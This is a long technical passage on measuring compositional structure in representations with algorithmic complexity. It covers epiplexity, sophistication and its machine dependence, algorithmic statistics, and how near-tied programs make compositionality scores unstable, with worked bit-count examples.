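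### Structure for an observer with limited computation

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, take a different approach and make the observer part of the definition. They consider only programs that can both sample from a distribution and calculate its probabilities within T steps. Among these, they choose the one with the shortest two-part code for a random variable X:

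$$P^* = \arg\min_P \big[|P| + \mathbb{E}\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big].$$

The length of this program, |P*|, is the *epiplexity* of X, the structure that such an observer can extract. The other term is the time-bounded entropy of X, the part that still looks random to the observer. If X is the representation Z and we also give the program the sentences W, the two terms correspond to K(f) and K(Z|W,f), the two parts of the rebuilding cost Q. Elmoznino and colleagues also focus on the model's part of a two-part code in their 2026 definition of compositional structure.

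A time limit changes what counts as random. The shortest program for the synthetic lookup tables could rerun the random number generator from its seed. Epiplexity concerns the distribution over all seeds, so a program can't store the right seed, and if the generator is secure, the program can't find the seed in polynomial time. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure generator has nearly maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

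Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity with neural networks in two ways. The prequential estimate is the area under the training curve above the final loss, much like Elmoznino and colleagues' estimate of K(f). The requential estimate trains a student network on data that a teacher network generates, and counts the bits needed to specify that data to someone who has the student. Across four groups of data sets, the prequential estimate was typically several times larger than the requential one, but the two correlated well, especially within each group. They recommend the prequential estimate for rough rankings, but warn that good agreement isn't guaranteed.

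Another experiment compared two Transformer architectures trained to predict the state of a simple cellular automaton after many steps. One model had to predict the final state directly, while the other, a looped model, could work through the intermediate states. At small compute budgets, the direct model had the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose as it learned more patterns. Above a certain budget, the looped model suddenly did better, probably because it had learned to apply the automaton's short rule repeatedly. Both the total description length and the epiplexity then fell sharply.

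The order of the data also affects the measurements. Finzi and colleagues trained Transformers on chess games in which the final position came either before or after the moves. Putting the position first gave higher epiplexity and higher time-bounded entropy, but the difference disappeared at small compute budgets. A short program can convert one format into the other, so their Kolmogorov complexities differ by at most a small constant.

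### Measurement error or part of the result

We can treat the effect of the network as measurement error. Each network then gives an upper bound on the same complexity once we include the length of its training program, so we should try several networks and keep the shortest result. Specifying which of ten probes we used adds only 3.3 bits. For the real tags in Voita and Titov's experiment, this gives prequential lengths of about 163,000, 87,000 and 107,000 bits, and the order of the layers doesn't change. But all ten networks may compress the data poorly, and Shaw and colleagues' experiment shows how much a network can miss.

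The alternative is to accept that the amount of structure depends on the observer. This makes sense if we want to know how much structure a particular kind of learner can use. An encrypted message, for example, has structure for someone with the key and none for anyone else. *TabMF* takes this view, describing its epiplexity scores as specific to the observer and protocol.

Even with epiplexity, some differences between networks' scores don't reflect the data. Epiplexity is defined by the best program within the time limit, so a badly tuned network still gives a wrong answer. Finzi and colleagues therefore optimise model size and training settings before reporting an estimate. The definition also fixes a universal machine, so specifying the computation doesn't remove the translation constant. They mention that one could restrict the programs further, to the models that one architecture and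 training procedure can reach. The network itself would then be the observer and little would count as error, but scores from different networks would measure different things.

Elmoznino and colleagues define their scores without a time limit, which fits the first view. Their interest in whether networks can reuse parts fits the second, and a score for that purpose should be reported with the network and its compute budget. Even then, a high score might not predict how well a network handles new tasks. *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (2026) gives a case where rankings by a description-length proxy for epiplexity don't match performance on data outside the training distribution.

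### From labels to compositionality scores

A description-length probe predicts labels from a representation, while the language-system score requires a network to predict the representation from sentences. Suppose we take the lookup table with an arbitrary vector for each sentence and append to each vector a number that gives the part of speech of the sentence's first word. A probe can easily predict that label, but the rest of each vector is still arbitrary. Short codes for labels therefore aren't evidence that a representation is compositional.

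The evidence about the measuring method carries over. The probes predicted the same labels from each of ELMo's layers, just as two languages can describe the same Z, so the numerator was the same and only the conditional code length varied. Clearly separated code lengths stayed in the same order when the probe's size changed. This is some support for rankings with a large margin, though vectors with hundreds of numbers may be harder to predict than 45 kinds of tag.

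Two close scores could still change order when the probe changes. With the prequential code, layer 1's compression score was between 1.20 and 1.27 times layer 2's, depending on the probe. This variation of about 6% would be enough to reverse a 2% lead like the one we considered for Japanese over German.

The agents' languages have a different problem, because there are few bits to compare. The two kinds of training for the agents differ by at most 384 bits, whereas in the relations task, switching codes turned a lead of about 400 bits for layer 1 into a lead of about 200 for layer 2.

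## Scores that depend on which model is shortest

So far, changing the machine, the notation or the network has changed scores by changing how many bits each term takes. The intrinsic score can also change because a different program becomes the shortest. The new program may have nearly the same total length but divide it very differently between P, the bits for the parts, and Q, the bits for rebuilding.

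### Two programs of nearly equal length

Suppose that two programs print the same Z. The wordy program spends most of its bits on sentences, and the terse program spends most of them on the semantics and its corrections:

| | P (bits) | Q (bits) | Total (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordy program | 5,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 6 |
| Terse program | 1,000 | 5,010 | 6,010 | 1.2 |

The wordy program is 10 bits shorter, so Z scores 6. On a machine with a built-in instruction that saves the terse program 20 bits, the terse program is the shorter one, at 5,990 bits, and Z scores 1.2. K(Z) has changed by 10 bits, well within what the invariance theorem allows, but the score has fallen to a fifth of its old value. If the 20 bits had instead lengthened the wordy program's semantics, and that program had remained the shorter one, the score would have fallen only to 5.9.

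The language-system score doesn't have this problem, because its sentences are given, so the safe distance we calculated for rankings applies only to it. If another representation has an intrinsic score of 3 on both machines, Z ranks above it on one and below it on the other.

### When near-ties are likely

Two programs that compress Z in unrelated ways will rarely be within 20 bits of each other in length. In our first example, the lookup table and the joined word vectors differed by 239,200 bits. Even when the lengths of two programs cross as the data grow, they are close only briefly. In the synthetic representations with four words per table entry, using the table saves about 373 bits per row compared with listing Z, which makes up for the length of the table itself after roughly 3,700 rows. Because the gap changes by 373 bits with each row, a 20-bit advantage could change which program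 is shorter at no more than one row count.

Near-ties become likely when a program can move bits between P and Q without changing its total length. Coin tosses take one bit each wherever the program stores them. Suppose Z has 1,000 rows, five coin tosses determine each row, and a semantics for all five takes 1,000 bits. The wordy program writes all five tosses as words. The terse program writes one toss as a word and encodes the other four in the corrections. We can assume each of these four moves a number by one grid step, so correcting it takes one bit. This moves 4,000 bits from P to Q, and the totals differ only because the two programs need slightly different code.

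More data doesn't help in this case. With a million rows, the gap is still 10 bits, but the wordy program now scores 5,001 and the terse one 1.25.

The synthetic lookup tables have the same ambiguity. In the default case, the parts take 53,158 bits, the table 348 and the noise 129,515, for a score of 1.41. But a program could also treat every noise value as an extra word. If the distribution over sentences gives these words a bell curve, they take the same 129,515 bits as before, and the semantics only has to add them to the joined vectors. Suppose that this requires 100 more bits of code in the semantics. The total rises by less than 0.1%, and the score becomes

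$$1 + \frac{53{,}158 + 129{,}515}{348 + 100} \approx 409.$$

Which of the two programs is shorter depends on the machine. Elmoznino and colleagues assume a form of program that already contains a routine for bell-curve corrections, which favours keeping noise out of the sentences. But a program without corrections doesn't need that routine and could be shorter without it.

The paper's definition of a sentence allows any finite vocabulary and any function from sentences to vectors, so it doesn't exclude words that encode noise. Discrete symbols can exactly describe any vectors stored to finite precision. This includes a smooth cloud of vectors, which we said earlier scores low because discrete symbols describe it badly. To exclude noise words, the definition would need a criterion that separates noise from structure.

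### Sophistication

Kolmogorov complexity counts structure and noise alike. Kolmogorov himself looked for a way to count only the structure, and Moshe Koppel later called such a measure sophistication. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) gives a version in which a model of a string x is any finite set S that contains x. Describing the set takes K(S) bits, and picking x out of it takes $\log_2|S|$ bits. The sophistication of x is the complexity of the simplest set whose two-part description is within c bits of the shortest possible:

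$$\text{soph}_c(x) = \min\{K(S) : x \in S,\; K(S) + \log_2|S| \le K(x) + c\}.$$

Take a string of 1,000 bits of which 900 are ones, but which is otherwise random. If we invent plausible complexities for the sets, three models of it look like this:

| Model | K(S) | Bits to pick out x | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 1,000 bits | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| All such strings with 900 ones | 20 | 464 | 484 |
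| The set containing only x | 484 | 0 | 484 |

The last two models tie, although one contains 20 bits and the other 484. Sophistication uses the smaller one, so the number of ones counts as structure and their positions count as noise. A string of coin tosses has almost no sophistication, because the set of all strings of its length is a good enough model. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023), a survey of such two-part descriptions, recounts the reasoning that a random string's structure has an empty description.

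When two models give nearly the same total, the sophistication can depend on the tolerance c. Suppose that a 5,000-bit model gives a total of 6,000 bits and a 1,000-bit model gives 6,010. The sophistication is 5,000 if c is 5 and 1,000 if c is 15. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) proves more generally that changing the tolerance by a constant can change sophistication a great deal.

### Two problems for sophistication

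Changing the reference machine can have the same effect as changing the tolerance. In *The problem of Sophistication*, a talk on their conference paper, Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans ask that a measure of structure really measure structure, have no upper limit, and be independent of the machine up to a constant, as Kolmogorov complexity is. They argue that every published version fails at least one of these tests.

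The simplest version takes the model from the shortest program, whose first bits name a Turing machine and whose remaining bits are that machine's input. Bloem and his co-authors describe a universal machine that names the i-th Turing machine with a row of $2^i$ zeros. Naming a model that normally takes 400 bits would then need more storage than the observable universe contains. Kolmogorov complexity avoids this problem because a program can first switch to a more efficient machine. One can repair the definition by using the complexity of the model instead of the length of its name, as Elmoznino and colleagues do with K(f).

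Changing the machine then changes the size of each model only by a constant. But the definition compares totals with a fixed cut-off, so a constant change can add a model to the set of candidates or remove one. Bloem and colleagues describe two ways this goes wrong.

*Underfitting* occurs when too little information ends up in the model. A universal machine is a model of every string, with the string's shortest program as its input. The machine's size is fixed, and the combined length of machine and input is always within a constant of K(x). On some reference machines, the universal machine is always a candidate, so no string's sophistication can exceed a fixed limit. The usual remedy is to allow only total functions, which halt on every input. Bloem and colleagues reply that one can stop the universal machine after a number of steps given by the Ackermann function, which grows extremely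 fast. This gives a total function that behaves like the universal machine for any program with a remotely practical running time. On some reference machines, sophistication then measures none of the structure people find interesting in ordinary data.

In *overfitting*, the model contains too much. Some reference machines add a constant penalty to every model except sets with a single member. In the example above, a penalty of 50 bits raises the total for the set of strings with 900 ones to 534 bits. With a tolerance of 30 bits, only the set containing x alone remains, and the sophistication rises from 20 to 484 bits.

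Their paper, *Two problems for sophistication* (2015), concludes that it may be impossible to measure sophistication objectively. In the talk, they call their arguments for this general conclusion informal and say they would be happy to see someone refute them.

The intrinsic score has its own form of underfitting. Take the random vectors from the first ranking example, each with 240 coin tosses. A program can write every row as a sentence of 240 one-bit words, and the semantics only has to group the bits into numbers. If it takes 100 bits to do this, the score is

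$$1 + \frac{2{,}400{,}000}{100} = 24{,}001.$$

Under the program form that Elmoznino and colleagues assume, encoding the whole table's numbers in the corrections takes about 76,000 more bits than writing them as words, so the two options are not nearly tied. The corrections use a bell curve, which fits evenly spread numbers poorly and takes about a quarter of a bit more for each one.

The high score puts pure noise far above the joined word vectors, which scored 126, though one could defend it because independent numbers are parts that combine freely. We could exclude such sentences by limiting which functions count as a semantics, but the choice of this model class would affect the scores.

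### Replies from algorithmic statistics

Algorithmic statistics studies how well a model summarises an individual object. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi (2001), in *Algorithmic Statistics*, base it on two-part codes and look for the minimal sufficient statistic, the simplest model that still allows a nearly optimal description. The theory usually ignores differences that grow only with the logarithm of the string's length, which is a first reply to Bloem and colleagues. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) explains that a constant tolerance is too strict anyway, because two-part descriptions generally can't match K(x) to within a constant. If the tolerance grows with the string's length, any fixed penalty eventually becomes too small to exclude a good model.

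With the larger tolerance, the kind of model also matters less. In *Meaningful Information*, Paul Vitányi excludes universal models and shows that switching between finite sets, probability distributions and total functions changes the amount of structure by at most a logarithmic term.

This reply helps with long strings, but it doesn't resolve our near-ties. The total for the default synthetic representation is 183,000, and the logarithm of that is about 17 bits. We can't use a theory that ignores differences of a few times 17 bits to tell which of two programs is shorter when their lengths differ by 20 bits.

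Choosing the simplest model doesn't determine the score either. Sophistication counts the distribution over sentences and the semantics as the model, and treats both the sentences and the corrections as leftover data. In the default synthetic case, moving the noise from the corrections to the sentences increases the model only from about 355 to 455 bits, but raises the compositionality score from 1.41 to 409. The score depends on how the leftover data is divided between sentences and corrections, and algorithmic statistics gives no reason to make that division.

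A second reply changes the measure. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) calls the number of bits by which a two-part description exceeds the shortest one its discrepancy:

$$\Delta(x|S) = K(S) + \log_2|S| - K(x).$$

Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow proposed *coarse sophistication*, which adds this excess as a penalty instead of using a cut-off:

$$\text{csoph}(x) = \min_S\,[K(S) + \Delta(x|S)].$$

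When the 5,000-bit model gives a total description 10 bits shorter than the smaller model does, the coarse sophistication is 1,010 bits, which is the smaller model's 1,000 bits plus a penalty of 10. If a new machine puts the smaller model 10 bits ahead, the coarse sophistication is about 1,000 bits. A change of machine can change it by at most three times the translation constant, because K(S) occurs twice in the formula and K(x) once. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* raises the objection that a slight change in the weight of the penalty can still have drastic effects.

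We can repair the intrinsic score in the same way, by dividing K(Z) by the smallest sum of Q and excess length for any program, rather than by the Q of the shortest program. In the opening example, this gives 6 on the first machine and 5,990/1,010, or about 5.9, on the second. This score is stable, but it may not be the one we want. For the default synthetic representation, the smallest sum would come from the program with noise words, giving a score of about 334.

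*Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) states that sophistication can be defined independently of the machine. This doesn't contradict the finite-string examples of Bloem and colleagues, because the paper discusses sequences of growing length, where constants matter less. The paper also points out a different weakness of sophistication, which grows without limit even for simple processes that depend on a real number. For example, the more often we toss a biased coin, the more digits of its bias are worth recording.

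We also can't confirm which program is shortest. Finzi and colleagues, who introduced epiplexity, explain that highly sophisticated strings exist but that nobody can identify a specific one. Chaitin's incompleteness theorem shows that no formal system can prove that a string's complexity exceeds a certain limit, often only a few thousand bits. We may find a shorter program than the one we have, but for a large Z we can't prove that none exists. An imperfect search can therefore change the score even on a fixed machine, for example if the wordy program it finds is 50 bits longer than the best wordy one and the terse program it finds is 30 bits longer than the best terse one.

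### A definition based on how parts combine

In *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026), Elmoznino and colleagues drop the ratio of complexities and no longer need sentences. They divide an object into parts and ask whether the best model of the whole contains anything that the best models of the parts don't.

They explain the idea with programs and their libraries of reusable functions. Suppose the same block of code occurs once in each of two program fragments. Defining a function for the block would not shorten either fragment, but it would shorten a program that contains both, so the combined program's library includes a function that neither fragment's library has. If the second fragment only reuses the first one's library, the combined library contains nothing new. If the fragments are unrelated, the combined library is larger, but only because it contains both of theirs.

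For a string x, they take the models that give the shortest two-part description and, if several tie, choose the one with the lowest complexity. They call it the Occam's razor model $m_x$. If x consists of two parts whose own Occam's razor models are $m_a$ and $m_b$, the amount of novel compositional structure is

$$C = K(m_x \mid m_a, m_b).$$

Repeating this for the parts of the parts gives a profile of where in the object, and at what scale, new structure appears.

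The definition assumes that each of the three models is unique. An exact tie between two models would leave the score undefined, but near-ties are the more serious problem. Suppose a joint model contains 1,000 bits of new structure and gives a total description 10 bits shorter than the two part-models side by side. The score is then 1,000, but it falls to about zero if a new machine shortens the side-by-side description by 20 bits relative to the joint one.

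Elmoznino and colleagues address such terms in two notes. In the first, they assume, as we saw earlier, that the omitted machine-dependent constants and logarithmic terms are too small to change a comparison. For this definition, the assumption has to hold for the choice of model as well as for the final score. In our example, a difference of only 10 bits produces a score as large as 1,000.

The second note concerns a theorem about algorithmic mutual information, the number of bits one saves by describing two parts together:

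$$I = K(x_a) + K(x_b) - K(x),$$

where $x_a$ and $x_b$ are the two parts of x.

If C is positive, the theorem implies that I is positive too, assuming a new joint model never exactly ties with the separate descriptions. The reverse doesn't hold, because describing two parts with the same model together saves bits but reveals nothing new. Elmoznino and colleagues call the theorem an idealised argument, since the omitted terms can change whether C or I counts as positive. A rigorous version would need thresholds larger than those terms instead of zero, and the joint model would have to beat the separate descriptions by more than those terms.

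The required margin would exclude our example, because a lead of 10 bits wouldn't count. But it would apply only to the comparison with the separate descriptions. Two joint models could still be nearly the same length, one with 1,000 bits of new structure and the other with 4,000, and the score would depend on which was shorter.

Some of the omitted terms are also larger than the first note suggests. Elmoznino and colleagues conclude that $K(m_x)$ is the smallest total score x can have when one keeps dividing it until every part is a single bit. Their proof gives a lower bound of $K(m_x)$ minus a term that can grow in proportion to the length of x. Since $K(m_x)$ can't be much larger than that length, the omitted term may be as large as $K(m_x)$ itself.

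The profile also depends on how one divides the object. Elmoznino and colleagues suspect that the natural division gives the highest total score, but leave this as an open problem. The invariance theorem does not cover this choice, because different divisions produce different strings to model.

### A score for two chosen codes

Nobody can compute the ideal definition, so Elmoznino and colleagues replace it with two practical procedures. The procedure f fits a model to each part and to the whole, by looking for a short two-part description. The procedure g measures how many bits it takes to describe the model of the whole, given the models of the parts:

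$$C^{f,g} = L^g(m^f_x \mid m^f_a, m^f_b).$$

They describe the result as dependent on the coding strategy, not as a bound on the ideal quantity. A compressed file gives an upper bound on K(x) because it describes x itself. Here, f may select a different model from the ideal one, with either more or less new structure. Giving f more time can't make its best description longer, but it can change which model is selected and so raise or lower the score.

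### Strings scored with grammars

The first experiment looked for high-scoring strings of 128 symbols from an alphabet of eight. The model was a grammar whose rules could refer to other rules. For example, A → 01 and B → AA make B stand for 0101. The fitting procedure added a rule only if it shortened the whole description. To compare grammars, g matched their rules and counted only new or changed ones.

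Elmoznino and colleagues halved each string repeatedly until the pieces had four symbols, which gave 31 joins at five scales. They divided the score of each join by its length, averaged within each scale, and combined the five averages with extra weight on the lowest. An evolutionary search started from 10,000 random strings and ran for 2,000 generations, with 10 random seeds. For comparison, they ran the same search with a reward for the length of the whole string's grammar, which measures the amount of structure but ignores how parts combine.

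Their formulas show how a few extra bits of code affect a join. Suppose each of the eight symbols occurs 16 times in a string, a pattern containing each symbol once appears in both halves, and nothing else repeats often enough to justify a rule. Defining a rule for the pattern shortens the description by only 3.7 bits, from 384.0 to 380.3. But the rule is new to the whole string, so g counts 8 × log₂ 9, or 25.4 bits, for it.

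The code leaves out the bits that mark where each rule ends. If we added four bits per rule to mark this, the rule would no longer shorten the description, and the score of the join would fall from 25.4 to 0. A rule for a much longer pattern would shorten the description under either code.

Each search raised its own reward. Elmoznino and colleagues then analysed the strings with a standard grammar compressor, which adds a rule whenever a pattern repeats, even if the rule saves no bits. The grammars for strings from the compositionality search had fewer and shorter rules, but more levels of rules inside rules. In the strings from the structure search, the repeated patterns tended to be longer, sparser and less nested.

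This analysis only partly tests whether the result depends on the choice of code. The nesting is still visible when a different fitting procedure chooses the rules, but both procedures look for repeated substrings and describe them with the same kind of grammar.

The compositionality reward also counts new structure at every scale, while the structure reward is computed only on the whole string. Some of the extra depth may therefore come from averaging over scales rather than from comparing the whole with its parts. A third search that rewarded grammar length averaged over the same five scales would separate the two effects.

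### Images scored with coordinate networks

The second experiment used 64 by 64 pixel images with three colour channels and four intensities per channel. For each patch, f trained a small network to predict a pixel's colours from its position. f then estimated the bits in the network from how much its predictions improved during training. To score a join, g combined the networks for four neighbouring patches and retrained them until they imitated the network for the larger patch. The score was higher when they had more to learn.

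The patches ranged from 8 by 8 pixels to the whole image, which gave 85 models and 21 joins per image. The search ran for 600 generations on a population of 200 image-generating networks. It used only 3 seeds because it needed more computation, and it again included a reward for structure alone as a comparison.

The generating networks had similar sizes and depths under the two rewards, but under the compositionality reward they reused and combined their internal features more. The resulting images look more unified, with repeated shapes and a common palette, while the structure reward often produced unrelated vertical and horizontal bands of colour. Elmoznino and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to judge objectively by eye whether the images contain a hierarchy of features.

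The procedure also has a cut-off of the kind that makes sophistication unstable. It keeps a patch's network only if the network predicts held-out pixels better than a model that ignores position, by at least 0.02 bits per value and at least 2%. Otherwise, it sets the model's complexity to zero. For an 8 by 8 patch with 192 values, the first condition amounts to about 4 bits. The cut-off keeps random noise from counting as structure, but a patch near the limit can gain or lose its entire model because of a few bits. Each fit starts from new random weights and a new choice of held-out pixels, so the score of such a patch can change between runs of the same code.

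### How far the experiments test the score

Every seed used the same codes, so the experiments leave open, as Elmoznino and colleagues acknowledge, how stable the scores are across compressors.

The experiments show that one can compute the score and search for objects that maximise it. Under the chosen codes, high-scoring objects are recognisably different from objects that just have a large amount of structure. That isn't trivial, because a search will exploit any flaw in its reward, and a badly flawed score could have produced strings with no visible nesting. The experiments use grammars for strings and neural networks for images, which is some evidence that the idea isn't tied to one kind of model. But they never score the same objects with both codes, so we can't tell whether the two codes would rank objects alike.

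A direct test would be to rescore the same strings with a different compressor. The code is public, and the best string from each of the 10 seeds under each reward would be a useful start. These 20 strings would probably keep most of their order, because the search selected half of them for the property that the score measures. A harder test would use ordinary strings with similar scores and record the gap in bits between each string's best model and the runner-up. Where that gap is only a few bits, a different model could be best under the new compressor, and the score could be very different.
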